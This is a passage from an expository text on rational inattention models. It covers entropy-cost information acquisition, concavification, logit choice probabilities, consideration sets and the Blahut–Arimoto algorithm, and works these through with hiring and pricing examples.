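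Game theorists know this result as the splitting lemma. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault 2018) presents it as a basic tool of a theory that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler began in the 1960s. They wrote their work in 1966–68, according to *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side*, but it appeared as a book only in 1995. The term "Bayes plausible" comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow 2011), which proves the same result for a sender choosing what a receiver will learn.

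### Net utility and the highest chord

Caplin and Dean define the *net utility* of action i at a posterior γ as its expected payoff plus λ times the entropy that remains:

N_i(γ) = Σ_ω γ(ω) u_i(ω) + λ H(γ).

Remaining entropy counts in the action's favour because the decision maker has not paid to remove it. The objective of the Shannon model becomes

Σ_i P_i N_i(γ_i) − λ H(μ).

The last term depends only on the prior, so the decision maker simply maximises average net utility subject to Bayes plausibility.

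With two states, this problem fits on a graph. Let the horizontal axis show the posterior probability of state 1, which from here on γ will denote when there are only two states. In the running example, with λ at 0.5, the curves are

N_f(γ) = γ + 0.5 H(γ) and N_g(γ) = 1 − γ + 0.5 H(γ).

Each curve has a single hump. The curve for f peaks towards the right, the curve for g peaks towards the left, and they cross at 0.5. A plan consists of one point on each curve, joined by a straight line, or chord. The prior is the average of the two posteriors, weighted by their frequencies, so the average net utility is the height of the chord above the prior. The best plan has the highest chord at the prior, 0.6.

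| Plan | Posterior when taking f | Posterior when taking g | Height above 0.6 | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn nothing, take f | 0.6 | – | 0.9365 | 0.600 |
| Test right 80% of the time | 0.857 | 0.273 | 1.0437 | 0.707 |
| Full information | 1 | 0 | 1.0000 | 0.663 |
| Highest chord | 0.881 | 0.119 | 1.0635 | 0.727 |

The net payoff is the height less λH(μ), which is 0.3365.

The higher of the two curves at each belief forms two humps with a dip between them. A string stretched tightly over the humps gives the highest chord for every prior at once. It traces the lowest concave function that is nowhere below the curves, and constructing this function is called *concavification*. Over the dip, the string is straight and lies above both curves, so the decision maker gains from information, and the best posteriors are the beliefs where the string meets the humps. Where the string rests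 on a curve, the decision maker does best to learn nothing. With three states, the curves become surfaces over a triangle of beliefs, and a flat sheet replaces the straight part of the string. The same construction works in higher dimensions.

If information had no cost, the curves would be the straight lines γ and 1 − γ, and the highest chord would join their ends, where the decision maker is certain. The entropy cost bends each line into a concave curve. Because entropy has infinite slope at 0 and 1, both curves peak strictly between those points, and a decision maker who faces this cost never chooses to become certain.

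The graph also helps identify plans that satisfy the usual first-order conditions without being optimal. Caplin and Dean point out that such plans can exist because the problem is not convex when frequencies and posteriors are the unknowns. In the example, always taking f is not optimal, even though a line touches the curve for f at 0.6 and lies above it everywhere else. The curve for g rises well above this line on the left, so a chord to that part of the curve does better. A plan is optimal when a single line, or flat sheet, touches the curve of every action in the plan and lies on or above the curves of all the others.

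### The invariant likelihood ratio condition

The touching condition leads directly to a formula for the posteriors. Let t(ω) be the height of the sheet at the belief that state ω is certain. Because the sheet is flat, its height at any other belief γ is Σ_ω γ(ω) t(ω). The surface for an action i in the plan touches the sheet at γ_i and is nowhere above it. So γ_i maximises

Σ_ω γ(ω) [u_i(ω) − t(ω)] + λ H(γ),

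and the maximum is zero.

This has the same form as the problem that Fosgerau and colleagues use to explain the exponentials in the logit formula, except that the probabilities now range over states instead of actions. The solution is again a logit. Each γ_i(ω) is proportional to e^([u_i(ω) − t(ω)]/λ), and the maximum is λ times the logarithm of the sum of these terms. Since the maximum is zero, the terms already sum to one, and

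γ_i(ω) = e^(u_i(ω)/λ) e^(−t(ω)/λ).

The last factor does not depend on the action. Hence, for any two actions i and j that the decision maker sometimes takes,

**γ_i(ω) / e^(u_i(ω)/λ) = γ_j(ω) / e^(u_j(ω)/λ) in every state ω.**

Caplin and Dean call this the *invariant likelihood ratio* condition. *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) also uses a convex conjugate and obtains optimality conditions for a much wider family of information costs.

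Taking logarithms gives

u_i(ω) − u_j(ω) = λ [ln γ_i(ω) − ln γ_j(ω)].

For every pair of actions and in every state, the difference in payoffs divided by the difference in log posteriors therefore equals λ. An observer who knows the payoffs and has a record of choices in each state can calculate λ from one pair of actions, then check it against other pairs, states and stakes. Caplin and Dean used this approach in a laboratory experiment.

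The condition is the logit formula seen through Bayes' rule. The posterior after a recommendation to take i is μ(ω) P_i(ω) / P_i. Substituting the logit formula for P_i(ω), with Z(ω) again for its denominator, gives

γ_i(ω) = μ(ω) e^(u_i(ω)/λ) / Z(ω).

So all the actions share the ratio μ(ω)/Z(ω), and Matějka and McKay's normalisation condition requires the probabilities in each posterior to sum to one.

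### Solving the running example

For f and g, e^(u/λ) is e² when the action matches the state and 1 when it does not. Write p for the posterior on state 1 when the decision maker takes f, and q for the posterior on state 1 when the decision maker takes g. The invariant likelihood ratio condition gives one equation for each state:

p / e² = q and 1 − p = (1 − q) / e².

Substituting p = e²q into the other equation gives q = 1/(e² + 1), or about 0.119, and therefore p = e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.881. The prior does not appear in either equation. It enters only through Bayes plausibility, which requires 0.881 P_f + 0.119 (1 − P_f) = 0.6, so that

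P_f = (0.6 − 0.119) / (0.881 − 0.119) ≈ 0.631.

The decision maker is right with probability 0.881 after either recommendation. Both posteriors have entropy 0.365, compared with 0.673 for the prior, so the decision maker acquires about 0.308 nats of information. The information cost is 0.154, and the net payoff is 0.727. Applying the formula from the proof above to these posteriors and frequencies gives the same choice probabilities as the logit formula.

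In this example the highest chord is level because the two curves are mirror images. Now suppose a suitable first applicant is worth 2 instead of 1. The same two equations, with e⁴ in place of e² in state 1, give posteriors of 0.867 and 0.016, and the chord slopes upwards. The employer now needs very strong evidence to pass over the first applicant and accepts slightly weaker evidence to hire them. The frequency of f rises to 0.686. Mistakes fall from 7.3 to 0.8 per cent in state 1 but rise from 18.8 to 22.9 per cent in state 2.

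*A Comment on Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets* (Engh, 2026) splits the problem in two, which also makes it possible to see what goes wrong when the frequencies are not optimal. In the inner problem, the frequencies are fixed and the decision maker chooses only how to match actions to states. This is an optimal transport problem, meaning one of matching one distribution to another, and it has exactly one solution for any set of frequencies. The outer problem is to choose the frequencies.

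If a quota forces the employer to hire each applicant half the time, the best posteriors are 0.948 and 0.252, and the net payoff falls from 0.727 to 0.704. In both states, the ratio γ_i(ω)/e^(u_i(ω)/λ) for f is 51 per cent of the ratio for g. In Engh's analysis, this gap measures how much the decision maker would gain by moving weight from one action to the other. Without the quota, the employer would hire the first applicant more often, until the two ratios were equal.

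The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard method for larger problems, finds the correct weights iteratively. It starts from trial weights and computes μ(ω) e^(u_i(ω)/λ) / Z(ω) for each action and state. If the weights are wrong, these numbers do not sum to one over the states, so they are not proper posteriors. In the example, trial weights of one half give sums of 1.152 for f and 0.848 for g. The algorithm multiplies each weight by its sum, which raises the weight on f to 0.576, then repeats. Over the next three rounds, the weight on f rises to 0.608, 0.621 and 0.627, and it converges to 0.631.

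### What happens when the prior changes

Because the calculation of the two posteriors did not use the prior, they stay the same when the prior changes, as long as it remains between 0.119 and 0.881. On the graph, the prior moves beneath the same chord. Caplin and Dean call this property *locally invariant posteriors*. With more states, the property holds for every prior that is a weighted average of the original posteriors. If the prior in the example lies outside the interval, no frequencies can make the two posteriors average to it, and the decision maker acquires no information.

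| Prior on state 1 | P_f | P_f(1) | P_f(2) | Mutual information (nats) | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.106 | 0.467 | 0.016 | 0.135 | 0.813 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.328 | 0.717 |
| 0.6 | 0.631 | 0.927 | 0.188 | 0.308 | 0.727 |
| 0.8 | 0.894 | 0.984 | 0.533 | 0.135 | 0.813 |

The decision maker is right 88.1 per cent of the time in every row. Within this range, a decision maker with a more informative prior acquires less information to reach that accuracy. The net payoff is therefore lowest at even odds, where the decision maker has the most left to learn.

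Choice frequencies respond strongly to the prior. Since P_f = (μ − 0.119)/0.762, where μ is the prior on state 1, each percentage point added to the prior raises the frequency of f by about 1.3 points. A decision maker who can redesign the test keeps the posterior at which each action is chosen constant, so only the choice frequencies change. With the fixed 80 per cent test, each added point would raise the frequency by only 0.6 points, and the posteriors would also change. For example, raising the prior from 0.6 to 0.7 would raise the posterior after a signal for state 1 from 0.857 to 0.903.

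This makes the model easier to apply, since the solution for one prior is also the solution for many others. The invariance is open to doubt as a description of behaviour, and *Information Design Possibility Set* (2018) lists it among the debatable predictions of rational inattention. In *Posterior Separable Cost of Information*, Denti gives an example in which full information is optimal at even odds. If the cost has this invariance property, the decision maker must still acquire full information when the prior is almost certain and the stakes are slightly higher. Denti finds this counterintuitive, because someone who is nearly certain might acquire no information.

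Full information is never optimal under the entropy cost, but a milder version of the difficulty remains. At a prior of 0.88, the decision maker in the running example chooses a test that recommends g only about once in a thousand times. When it does, the probability of state 2 rises from 0.12 to 0.881. The test has almost no cost in the Shannon model because it reduces entropy by less than 0.002 nats on average. A real investigation may not be able to produce such rare but strong evidence at so low a cost.

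The two invariance conditions also depend on the form of the cost. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2017) show in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior* that locally invariant posteriors are characteristic of costs equal to the expected fall in some fixed measure of uncertainty, such as entropy. *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021) uses a different generalisation of mutual information, under which both conditions fail.

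### How many actions, and when the solution is unique

An employer facing two possible states and a hundred applicants never needs to consider more than two applicants. Suppose an optimal plan uses three posteriors, one for each applicant considered. Their points on the graph all lie on one straight line that is never below the graph, and the prior lies between some pair of them. The employer can use only that pair, adjusting the frequencies so that the posteriors still average to the prior. The plan's value is the line's height at the prior, so it does not change.

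Caplin and Dean use Carathéodory's theorem to extend this argument to any number of states. Beliefs over M states have M − 1 free probabilities, and the theorem implies that a prior that is an average of many posteriors is also an average of at most M of them. So there is always an optimal plan with no more actions than states. This bound relies on the cost being linear in mutual information. When the cost is a convex function of mutual information, *Information Design Possibility Set* derives a limit of twice as many actions as states.

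An optimal plan may also use more actions. Suppose a third applicant, h, has a well-known record and would be worth 0.717 in either state. The net utility of h is 0.717 + 0.5 H(γ), which peaks at even odds with a height of 1.0635. The chord between f and g has the same height, so the curve for h touches it at its midpoint. At a prior of 0.6, the employer can then choose between f and g as before, or ignore g and choose f with frequency 0.263 at a posterior of 0.881 and h with frequency 0.737 at a posterior of 0.5. Both plans have a net payoff of 0.727, as does any mixture of them.

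Caplin and Dean, who give a similar example, rule out such ties with a condition on the payoffs. For each action, the values of e^(u_i(ω)/λ), one per state, are the coordinates of a point. The solution is unique if these points are *affinely independent*, which for three points means that they do not lie on one line. In the example, f is at (7.389, 1), g is at (1, 7.389) and h is at (4.195, 4.195), halfway between them, so the condition fails. If h were worth slightly less than 0.717, its curve would fall below the chord and the employer would never hire that applicant.

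Affine independence is sufficient for a unique solution but not necessary. With two states, no four points can be affinely independent, but adding hopeless applicants to f and g does not create a second solution. When several plans are optimal, they differ only in how often the decision maker takes each action. If the prior gives every state a positive probability, only one hyperplane is tangent to the concavified surface at the prior, and this hyperplane determines the posterior for every action that any optimal plan uses.

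When the list of actions is infinite, an optimal plan may not exist. Engh proves that one does exist if the set of actions is compact (for a range of prices, this means the range is bounded and includes its endpoints) and payoffs never drop suddenly at a limit. The logit formula then still holds, with an integral over actions in its denominator. Engh concludes that economists may replace a continuous choice, such as a price, with a finely spaced finite list.

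### The same geometry with a sender

Aumann and Maschler used concavification to study how much a player should reveal. In their model, two players repeat a zero-sum game. Only the first player knows which of two payoff tables applies, but the opponent can learn about it from the first player's moves. Renault describes a case in which the tables are equally likely and the first player gains nothing in the long run by either ignoring this information or using it openly. If the first player instead randomises so that the opponent's belief moves from 1/2 to either 1/4 or 3/4, the first player can then guarantee a payoff of 1 per round. The payoff from revealing nothing further is 0 at a belief of 1/2 and 1 at beliefs of 1/4 and 3/4, so the chord joining the two outer points has a height of 1 at 1/2.

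In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model of persuasion, a sender designs the information structure and a receiver acts on the signal. Their main example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the just verdict. Both start with a probability of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty, so the judge would acquit without further evidence. The prosecutor can choose any investigation but must report the result in full. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 if the judge's posterior probability of guilt is below 0.5, and 1 otherwise. The highest chord of this payoff function above the prior of 0.3 joins the posteriors 0 and 0.5, so the best investigation produces these two posteriors. Bayes plausibility requires them to average to the prior, which fixes their frequencies at 0.4 and 0.6. This investigation always indicates guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so with probability 3/7 when the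 defendant is innocent. The judge therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants, although only 30 per cent are guilty.

Here too, the posteriors stay the same when the prior changes. For any prior below one half, the prosecutor chooses posteriors of 0 and 0.5, and the judge convicts with a probability of twice the prior. But the prosecutor's information is free, and the curve whose points the chord connects reflects the prosecutor's interests and the judge's response. In rational inattention, the same person chooses the information and acts on it, and the curve bends because information is costly.

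The prosecutor raises the judge's belief in guilt only to 0.5, where the judge is indifferent between the verdicts, and lowers it to 0 when the judge acquits. The judge then reaches the just verdict 70 per cent of the time, the same as by acquitting everyone. If the judge designed the investigation instead, with the same payoff of 1 for a just verdict and an information cost of 0.5 per nat, the posteriors on guilt would be 0.881 and 0.119, as in the running example. The judge would then convict 24 per cent of defendants, and 88 per cent of those convicted would be guilty.

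## When no information is bought and which actions are never taken

The logit formula does not show which actions have positive weight. In the running example, a decision maker who is 90 per cent sure of state 1 always takes f, so g has zero weight. The derivation of the formula gives a reduced objective that depends only on the weights, and this objective shows when a weight should be zero.

### Yang's conditions for two actions

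Call the actions 1 and 0. Let Δu(ω) = u_1(ω) − u_0(ω) be the gain from taking action 1 instead of action 0, let p be the weight on action 1, and write E for the average over the prior. The reduced objective is then

E[u_0] + λ E ln [1 + p (e^(Δu/λ) − 1)].

This is concave in p, so the slopes at the two ends settle the matter. At p = 0 the slope is λ(E e^(Δu/λ) − 1). If it is zero or negative, the objective never rises, and the decision maker should always take action 0. At p = 1 the slope is λ(1 − E e^(−Δu/λ)). If it is zero or positive, the objective never falls, and the decision maker should always take action 1. In all other cases the peak lies in between. These are the three cases that Yang proves:

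| Condition | Optimal behaviour |
|---|---|
| E e^(−Δu/λ) ≤ 1 | Always take action 1, learn nothing |
| E e^(Δu/λ) ≤ 1 | Always take action 0, learn nothing |
| Both averages above 1 | Learn something, sometimes take each action |

In the first two cases the best signal carries no information. Their conditions cannot both hold unless the actions always have the same payoff, because the average of e^(−x) is at least one divided by the average of e^x.

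The exponentials arise because the decision maker could acquire a rare but strong signal. Suppose a decision maker who always takes action 0 considers adding a signal that seldom appears, leads to a posterior γ and recommends action 1. Each time the signal appears, it yields the average of Δu under γ and costs about λ times the relative entropy of γ with respect to the prior. With the best choice of γ, the gain minus the cost is λ ln E e^(Δu/λ), which is positive exactly when E e^(Δu/λ) is above 1. For example, with a prior of 0.9 and λ at 0.5, the best rare signal in favour of g lowers the probability of state 1 from 0.9 to 0.14. Switching to g would then gain 0.717, but the signal would cost 0.792 per appearance, so the decision maker does not acquire it.

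In the running example, the gain from f over g is 1 in state 1 and −1 in state 2. With μ as the prior on state 1, the condition for always taking f is

μ e^(−1/λ) + (1 − μ) e^(1/λ) ≤ 1,

which simplifies to μ ≥ e^(1/λ) / (1 + e^(1/λ)). The right side is the posterior on state 1 when the decision maker takes f, so with λ at 0.5 learning again stops at a prior of 0.881. At a prior of 0.6, the condition becomes e^(1/λ) ≤ 1.5, so learning stops once λ reaches 1/ln 1.5, or about 2.47. It fades out gradually before that point, and at a λ of 2 the decision maker still acquires 0.010 nats. With a fixed fee for a fixed piece of information, the amount acquired would instead drop to zero all at once.

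Any two actions have at most one such cutoff. As a function of 1/λ, the average E e^(−Δu/λ) is convex and starts at 1. If action 1 is better on average but worse in some states, the average first falls below 1 and later rises through 1 exactly once. As the information cost λ rises, learning therefore stops at the cutoff and does not resume. If the two actions have the same expected payoff under the prior but differ in some states, there is no cutoff, because E e^(−Δu/λ) and E e^(Δu/λ) are both above 1 for every λ and the decision maker always learns something.

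Yang's example with a normally distributed gain shows the same pattern. If Δu has mean t and variance 1, then E e^(−Δu/λ) = e^(−t/λ + 1/(2λ²)), and the decision maker learns nothing when |t| is at least 1/(2λ). When λ = 0.5, the cutoff is 1, so a decision maker with t = 1 takes action 1 without acquiring information, although it is the worse action 16 per cent of the time. A signal that revealed only which action is better would raise the expected payoff by 0.083, but it would convey 0.437 nats and cost 0.219.

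Because the exponential gives large losses extra weight, two risks with the same average loss can lead to different behaviour. Suppose λ is 2 and an applicant is usually worth 0.1 more than an empty post. If there is a 5 per cent chance of a loss of 1, the average E e^(−Δu/λ) is 0.986, and the employer hires without checking. If there is a 1 per cent chance of a loss of 5, the average is 1.064, and the employer investigates, then hires 89 per cent of good applicants and 38 per cent of disastrous ones. Yang uses these conditions to work out which securities a buyer will accept without investigating.

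### The inequality for untaken actions

With more than two actions, the slope has to be checked for each one. Given a set of weights, define for each action j the sum

S_j = Σ_ω μ(ω) e^(u_j(ω)/λ) / Z(ω),

where Z(ω) is again the denominator of the logit formula. Raising P_j adds to the reduced objective at the rate λS_j. The normalisation condition of Matějka and McKay sets S_j equal to 1 for every action that the decision maker sometimes takes. If S_j were above 1 for an untaken action, the decision maker could gain by moving a little weight to it. The best weights must therefore satisfy

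**S_j ≤ 1 for every action, with equality whenever P_j > 0.**

Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice*, prove that conditions of this kind are sufficient as well as necessary. The proof of sufficiency is short. Take any other weights Q_j and let Z_Q(ω) be the denominator that they produce. Since ln x is never more than x − 1, the change in the objective is

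λ Σ_ω μ(ω) ln [Z_Q(ω) / Z(ω)] ≤ λ [ Σ_j Q_j S_j − 1 ].

The weights Q_j sum to one and no S_j is above 1, so the right side is at most zero, which means no other weights can do better.

Caplin and Dean had already given the inequality in terms of posteriors. If the decision maker sometimes takes i and never takes j, then

Σ_ω γ_i(ω) e^([u_j(ω) − u_i(ω)]/λ) ≤ 1.

This inequality is stronger than the requirement that i be better than j after a recommendation to take i. Because the exponential is convex, the inequality implies that j has a lower expected payoff than i at γ_i, unless the two have the same payoff in every state that is still possible. The converse does not hold, since an action that is only slightly worse than i on average, but much better in some states, violates the inequality. The decision maker would gain by finding out more and sometimes taking that action. The required margin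 shrinks as information becomes more expensive. When information is nearly free, j can be left unused only if it is practically no better than i in any state that is likely after the recommendation.

The inequality also extends Yang's conditions. A decision maker with any number of actions should learn nothing and take i exactly when

Σ_ω μ(ω) e^([u_j(ω) − u_i(ω)]/λ) ≤ 1 for every other action j.

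We can check the rivals to i one at a time. If none of ten alternatives is worth investigating as the only rival to i, then investigating all ten together is not worthwhile either.

The logit formula and the normalisation condition for taken actions are not enough to identify the optimum, because neither covers the actions that the decision maker never takes, so even always taking g satisfies both. In Dean's account, one solves a problem by finding unconditional choice probabilities that satisfy the equality for taken actions, checking the inequality for all the others, and then using the logit formula to calculate choices in each state.

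### A safe alternative

Applicant h, whose value is the same in both states, tied with the plan for f and g when that value was 0.717. The inequality shows what happens at any other value, s. With λ at 0.5, the ratio μ(ω)/Z(ω) under the optimal plan for f and g is 1/(1 + e²) in both states. So S_h = 2e^(2s)/(1 + e²), and for a general λ the employer has no reason to hire h as long as

s ≤ λ ln [(1 + e^(1/λ)) / 2].

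With λ at 0.5, the right side is about 0.717, so an applicant h worth 0.70 is never hired. An employer who could learn nothing would prefer h to f (worth 0.60) and g (worth 0.40), but the plan that uses f and g yields 0.727 after the cost of information. The table shows what happens as s rises, with the prior at 0.6.

| s | P_f | P_g | P_h | Mutual information (nats) | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
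| 0.70 | 0.631 | 0.369 | 0 | 0.308 | 0.727 |
| 0.72 | 0.253 | 0 | 0.747 | 0.064 | 0.729 |
| 0.75 | 0.156 | 0 | 0.844 | 0.040 | 0.753 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.800 |

When s passes 0.717, the employer goes from never hiring h to hiring h about three quarters of the time, and stops hiring g. The employer's net payoff barely changes, but the employer now looks only for evidence strong enough to justify hiring f instead of h, and no longer for evidence in favour of g. At s = 0.72, h is worth less than the 0.727 from the old plan and is not the best applicant in either state, but investigating to choose between f and h yields more than investigating to choose between f and g. Once s reaches 0.788, the employer hires h without any investigation.

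The cutoff of 0.717 does not depend on the prior, which is easy to see geometrically. In *Geometric Methods for Finite Rational Inattention*, Armenter, Müller-Itten and Stangebye (2021) work with the same points as Caplin and Dean's test for a unique solution, with coordinates e^(u(ω)/λ), and call them *attention vectors*. Choosing weights means choosing a weighted average b of these points to maximise Σ_ω μ(ω) ln b(ω). The prior affects only this objective, while the payoffs and λ determine which averages are possible.

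In the example, the midpoint between the attention vectors of f and g is (4.195, 4.195). Applicant h, worth 0.70 in both states, has the vector (4.055, 4.055), which is lower in both coordinates. The employer therefore does better by moving any weight on h to f and g in equal parts, whatever the prior. In the simplest case, one action pays less than another in every state, and Matějka and McKay show that the decision maker never takes it. Here no single action is better than h in both states, but an equal mixture of the vectors for f and g is higher than h's vector in both.

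Converting the coordinates of the best average, b, back into payoffs gives a fictitious action. Replacing the original list with this action, or adding the action to the list, would leave the decision maker as well off as before. In the running example without h, the action would be hiring an applicant worth 0.808 in state 1 and 0.605 in state 2. Hiring this applicant without investigation yields 0.727 on average.

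A rise in the cost of information favours safe options. Armenter and colleagues give the example of a traveller who can take a train with a payoff of 0, a green bus or a red bus. One bus takes a direct route, worth 0.1, and the other makes a long detour, worth −0.9, but the traveller does not know which is which. The green bus is a double-decker, which adds 1/3 to its payoff. When λ is 0.25, the traveller never takes the train. When λ is 0.7, the traveller takes the train 68 per cent of the time and the green bus otherwise, and never takes the red bus. At a high enough λ, the traveller stops learning and always takes the train.

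The same happens with an applicant worth 0.70. At a prior of 0.6, the employer starts to hire h once λ exceeds about 0.555 and stops learning when λ reaches about 1.10. Without the safe applicant, the employer would keep learning until λ reached 2.47.

### Consideration sets

Marketing researchers and economists often assume that people choose in two steps, first narrowing a long list to a *consideration set* and then picking the best option from it. Caplin, Dean and Leahy show that rational inattention produces such sets without a separate first step. The set consists of the actions with positive weight. An action outside it is chosen with probability zero in every state, even those in which it would be the best choice. If the weights are read as adjustments to payoffs, the adjustment for such an action is minus infinity, as Fosgerau and colleagues point out.

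Caplin and his co-authors find that in simple settings the decision maker considers the options that are best on a stand-alone basis. Dean gives an example in which exactly one of N options is good. Option i is the good one with prior probability μ_i, and the options are numbered from the most to the least likely. A good option pays u_h and a bad one u_l. Let δ = e^((u_h − u_l)/λ) − 1. If i is the good option, Z is proportional to 1 + δP_i, so setting S_i to 1 requires μ_i/(1 + δP_i) to have the same value, c, for every option in the consideration set. For an option outside the set, P_i is zero and the inequality becomes μ_i ≤ c. The decision maker therefore considers exactly those options whose prior probability is above a cutoff. If there are K of them, adding up the weights gives

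c = (μ_1 + … + μ_K) / (K + δ) and P_i = (μ_i/c − 1) / δ.

The table applies these formulas to an employer with five applicants. Exactly one applicant is suitable and worth 1, and the others are worth 0.

| | Prior | P_i, λ = 0.25 | P_i, λ = 0.5 | P_i, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant 1 | 0.40 | 0.419 | 0.528 | 0.655 |
| Applicant 2 | 0.30 | 0.309 | 0.357 | 0.345 |
| Applicant 3 | 0.15 | 0.145 | 0.100 | 0 |
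| Applicant 4 | 0.10 | 0.091 | 0.015 | 0 |
| Applicant 5 | 0.05 | 0.036 | 0 | 0 |
| Cutoff c | | 0.017 | 0.091 | 0.188 |
| Chance that the person hired is suitable | | 0.932 | 0.676 | 0.512 |

As information becomes more expensive, the employer considers fewer applicants. Whichever applicant is hired, the chance that they are suitable is the same, because the employer demands stronger evidence before hiring a less promising one. When λ is 0.5, the employer learns nothing about the fifth applicant, whose probability of being suitable remains 0.05 after every signal. Even applicants in the consideration set may get little attention. If the fourth applicant is the suitable one, the employer hires that person only 10 per cent of the time.

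Many sets of applicants in this example satisfy the conditions for taken actions. Dean notes that a set of n options has a solution to those conditions whenever the prior probability of its least likely member, divided by the set's total prior probability, is above 1/(n + δ). With λ at 0.5, 21 of the 31 sets of applicants pass this test. One of them contains only the three least promising applicants, but the inequality for untaken actions excludes it because S for the first applicant would be 3.35. Only the set of the first four applicants satisfies all the conditions.

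Caplin and his co-authors find that in richer settings, the consideration set can only be identified as a whole. For example, when s is 0.70, the safe applicant h has the highest expected payoff under the prior and g has the lowest, but the employer considers g and not h. No score based only on each applicant's own expected payoff could produce this result. Applicant g is valuable because of the state in which f fails, and h becomes attractive only if it does better alongside f than g does.

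The consideration set also depends on the prior, and Caplin and his co-authors show that linear inequalities identify all the priors that lead to a given set. For a single action, these are the conditions for learning nothing, which are linear in μ. For larger sets, the invariant likelihood ratio condition links the posteriors, and the prior must be a weighted average of them. With s at 0.72, the employer considers:

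| Prior on state 1 | Consideration set |
|---|---|
| Below 0.117 | g |
| 0.117 to 0.496 | g and h |
| 0.496 to 0.504 | h |
| 0.504 to 0.883 | f and h |
| Above 0.883 | f |

An observer who saw only the choices an employer makes with a prior of 0.6 might conclude that g was a poor applicant, but with a prior of 0.4 the same employer would consider g and ignore f.

### Few actions from a continuous range

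Many decisions, such as setting a price, allow a continuous range of actions. Matějka and Sims (2011), in *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Tracking Problems*, proved for a broad class of cases that the optimal actions form a discrete set rather than covering the whole range, even when nothing in the payoffs or the prior is discrete. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Decision Problems*, developed this result and noted that such a decision maker will repeat the same actions when facing the same problem again.

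For example, suppose a firm's best price is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the firm loses the square of the difference between its price and the best one. If λ is at least 1/6, the firm learns nothing and always charges 0.5. If λ is 0.1, it charges one of two prices, 0.293 or 0.707, each half the time. The firm learns from its signal only whether the best price is probably high or low.

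This follows from the inequality for untaken actions. Let S(a) be the sum S_j when the action is to charge a price a. The firm can use a price only if S(a) = 1. With squared losses, S(a) is analytic, meaning that a power series represents it around every point. An analytic function that is constant over any interval is constant everywhere. But S(a) falls towards zero as a grows, because the best price is never above 1. S(a) therefore cannot equal 1 throughout any interval, and only finitely many prices between 0 and 1 can satisfy S(a) = 1.

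The argument does not apply if the best price follows a normal distribution, which has no upper or lower limit. S(a) can then equal 1 for every price, and the firm's signal and price are normally distributed, as in Sims's early work, unless λ is at least twice the variance of the best price, in which case the firm learns nothing. Dean describes this combination of squared losses and normal distributions as perhaps the best hope for a workhorse model, because it is simple to solve. But it hides the tendency to use only a few actions. When the best price is bounded, a shop may move back and forth between two prices even though it can change its price freely, because learning enough to use a third is not worthwhile. An economist who sees this might wrongly infer that changing prices is costly.

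### Computing the weights

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm repeatedly multiplies every weight P_i by its S_i. Each round first uses the logit formula to find the best choice probabilities when departures from the current weights are penalized. It then replaces the weights with the averages of those probabilities, which minimizes the penalty. The objective therefore never falls. Engh interprets the logarithm of S_i as an approximate guide to the gain from moving weight to action i, so that each round moves the weights in a direction that increases the objective.

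In the running example, each round removes more than half of the remaining error, and after six rounds the weight on f is within 0.001 of the correct value. The sums can also be used to decide when to stop, because the current value of the objective is at most λ times the logarithm of the largest S_i below its maximum. The proof is similar to the one for sufficiency. At starting weights of one half, this bound is 0.071, and the true shortfall is 0.010.

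Each round multiplies the weight on action j by its sum S_j, so a weight of zero stays at zero and every action must start with a positive weight. The algorithm also never removes an action completely. It only shrinks the weight on an action outside the consideration set, which can be very slow when S_j is close to 1. Adding the safe applicant with s = 0.70 to the running example gives S_h = 0.967 near the solution. If all three applicants start with equal weights, the algorithm needs about 180 rounds to bring the weight on h below 0.001.

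The problem is much worse when the list of prices is finely spaced. In the pricing example, a price 0.01 away from one of the two optimal prices has a sum of about 0.9998, so halving its weight takes more than 3,000 rounds. A researcher who stopped earlier would see two clusters of prices and might conclude that the firm uses dozens of prices. Engh notes that when there are several optimal solutions, the objective converges to its maximum, but this does not guarantee that the weights converge.

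Armenter and his co-authors instead search directly for the best average of attention vectors. This average has one coordinate for each state, however many actions there are, and it is unique even when the weights are not. Their algorithm solves a series of simpler quadratic problems and keeps track of which actions currently have positive weight, so it can drop an action entirely. On a price-setting problem from earlier work by Matějka, it was orders of magnitude faster than Blahut–Arimoto. In the journal version, Armenter, Müller‐Itten and Stangebye (2024) also report gains in speed and accuracy for dynamic problems.

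The optimality conditions also help researchers deal with the errors that remain in any numerical solution. Even if a researcher cannot tell exactly which actions belong to the consideration set, the conditions can identify a group of actions that together account for at least a chosen share of decisions. The actions outside the group then have a low combined probability. If people in an experiment or a market often take those actions, the researcher can reject the model without worrying that the conflict comes from rounding errors.

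## How the resulting choices differ from the standard logit model

As long as the prior and the list of actions stay the same, an analyst can hardly tell the Shannon model from an ordinary logit. The weights act like constants added to the payoffs, and researchers often include such constants in a logit to capture factors missing from their data, such as comfort and convenience. In the running example, with λ at 0.5 and a prior of 0.6, an analyst could fit the employer's choices exactly this way and might conclude that the employer likes the first applicant 0.269 more than the payoffs imply.

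This conclusion leads to wrong predictions when the prior changes. Suppose the prior on state 1 rises to 0.8. An analyst who took the constant for a taste would hold it fixed and expect the same choice probabilities in each state as before, with the employer hiring the first applicant 78 per cent of the time on average. But the weight on f rises with the prior, so the employer hires that applicant 89 per cent of the time. The weights also change when the list of actions changes.

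### Two weaker axioms

Luce derived the logit from the condition that the ratio of two options' probabilities does not depend on what else is available. Matějka and McKay replace this condition with two weaker ones, which compare choices across states while the prior stays the same. In their example, each action leads to a consequence that depends on the state:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
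|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | mug | mug | nothing |
| State 2 | pen | pen | T-shirt |
| State 3 | nothing | pen | T-shirt |

One axiom concerns pairs of actions whose consequences are the same in two states. For example, if action 2 leads to a pen and action 3 to a T-shirt in both state 2 and state 3, the ratio P_2(ω)/P_3(ω) must be the same in both states, even if action 1 leads to a pen in one and to nothing in the other.

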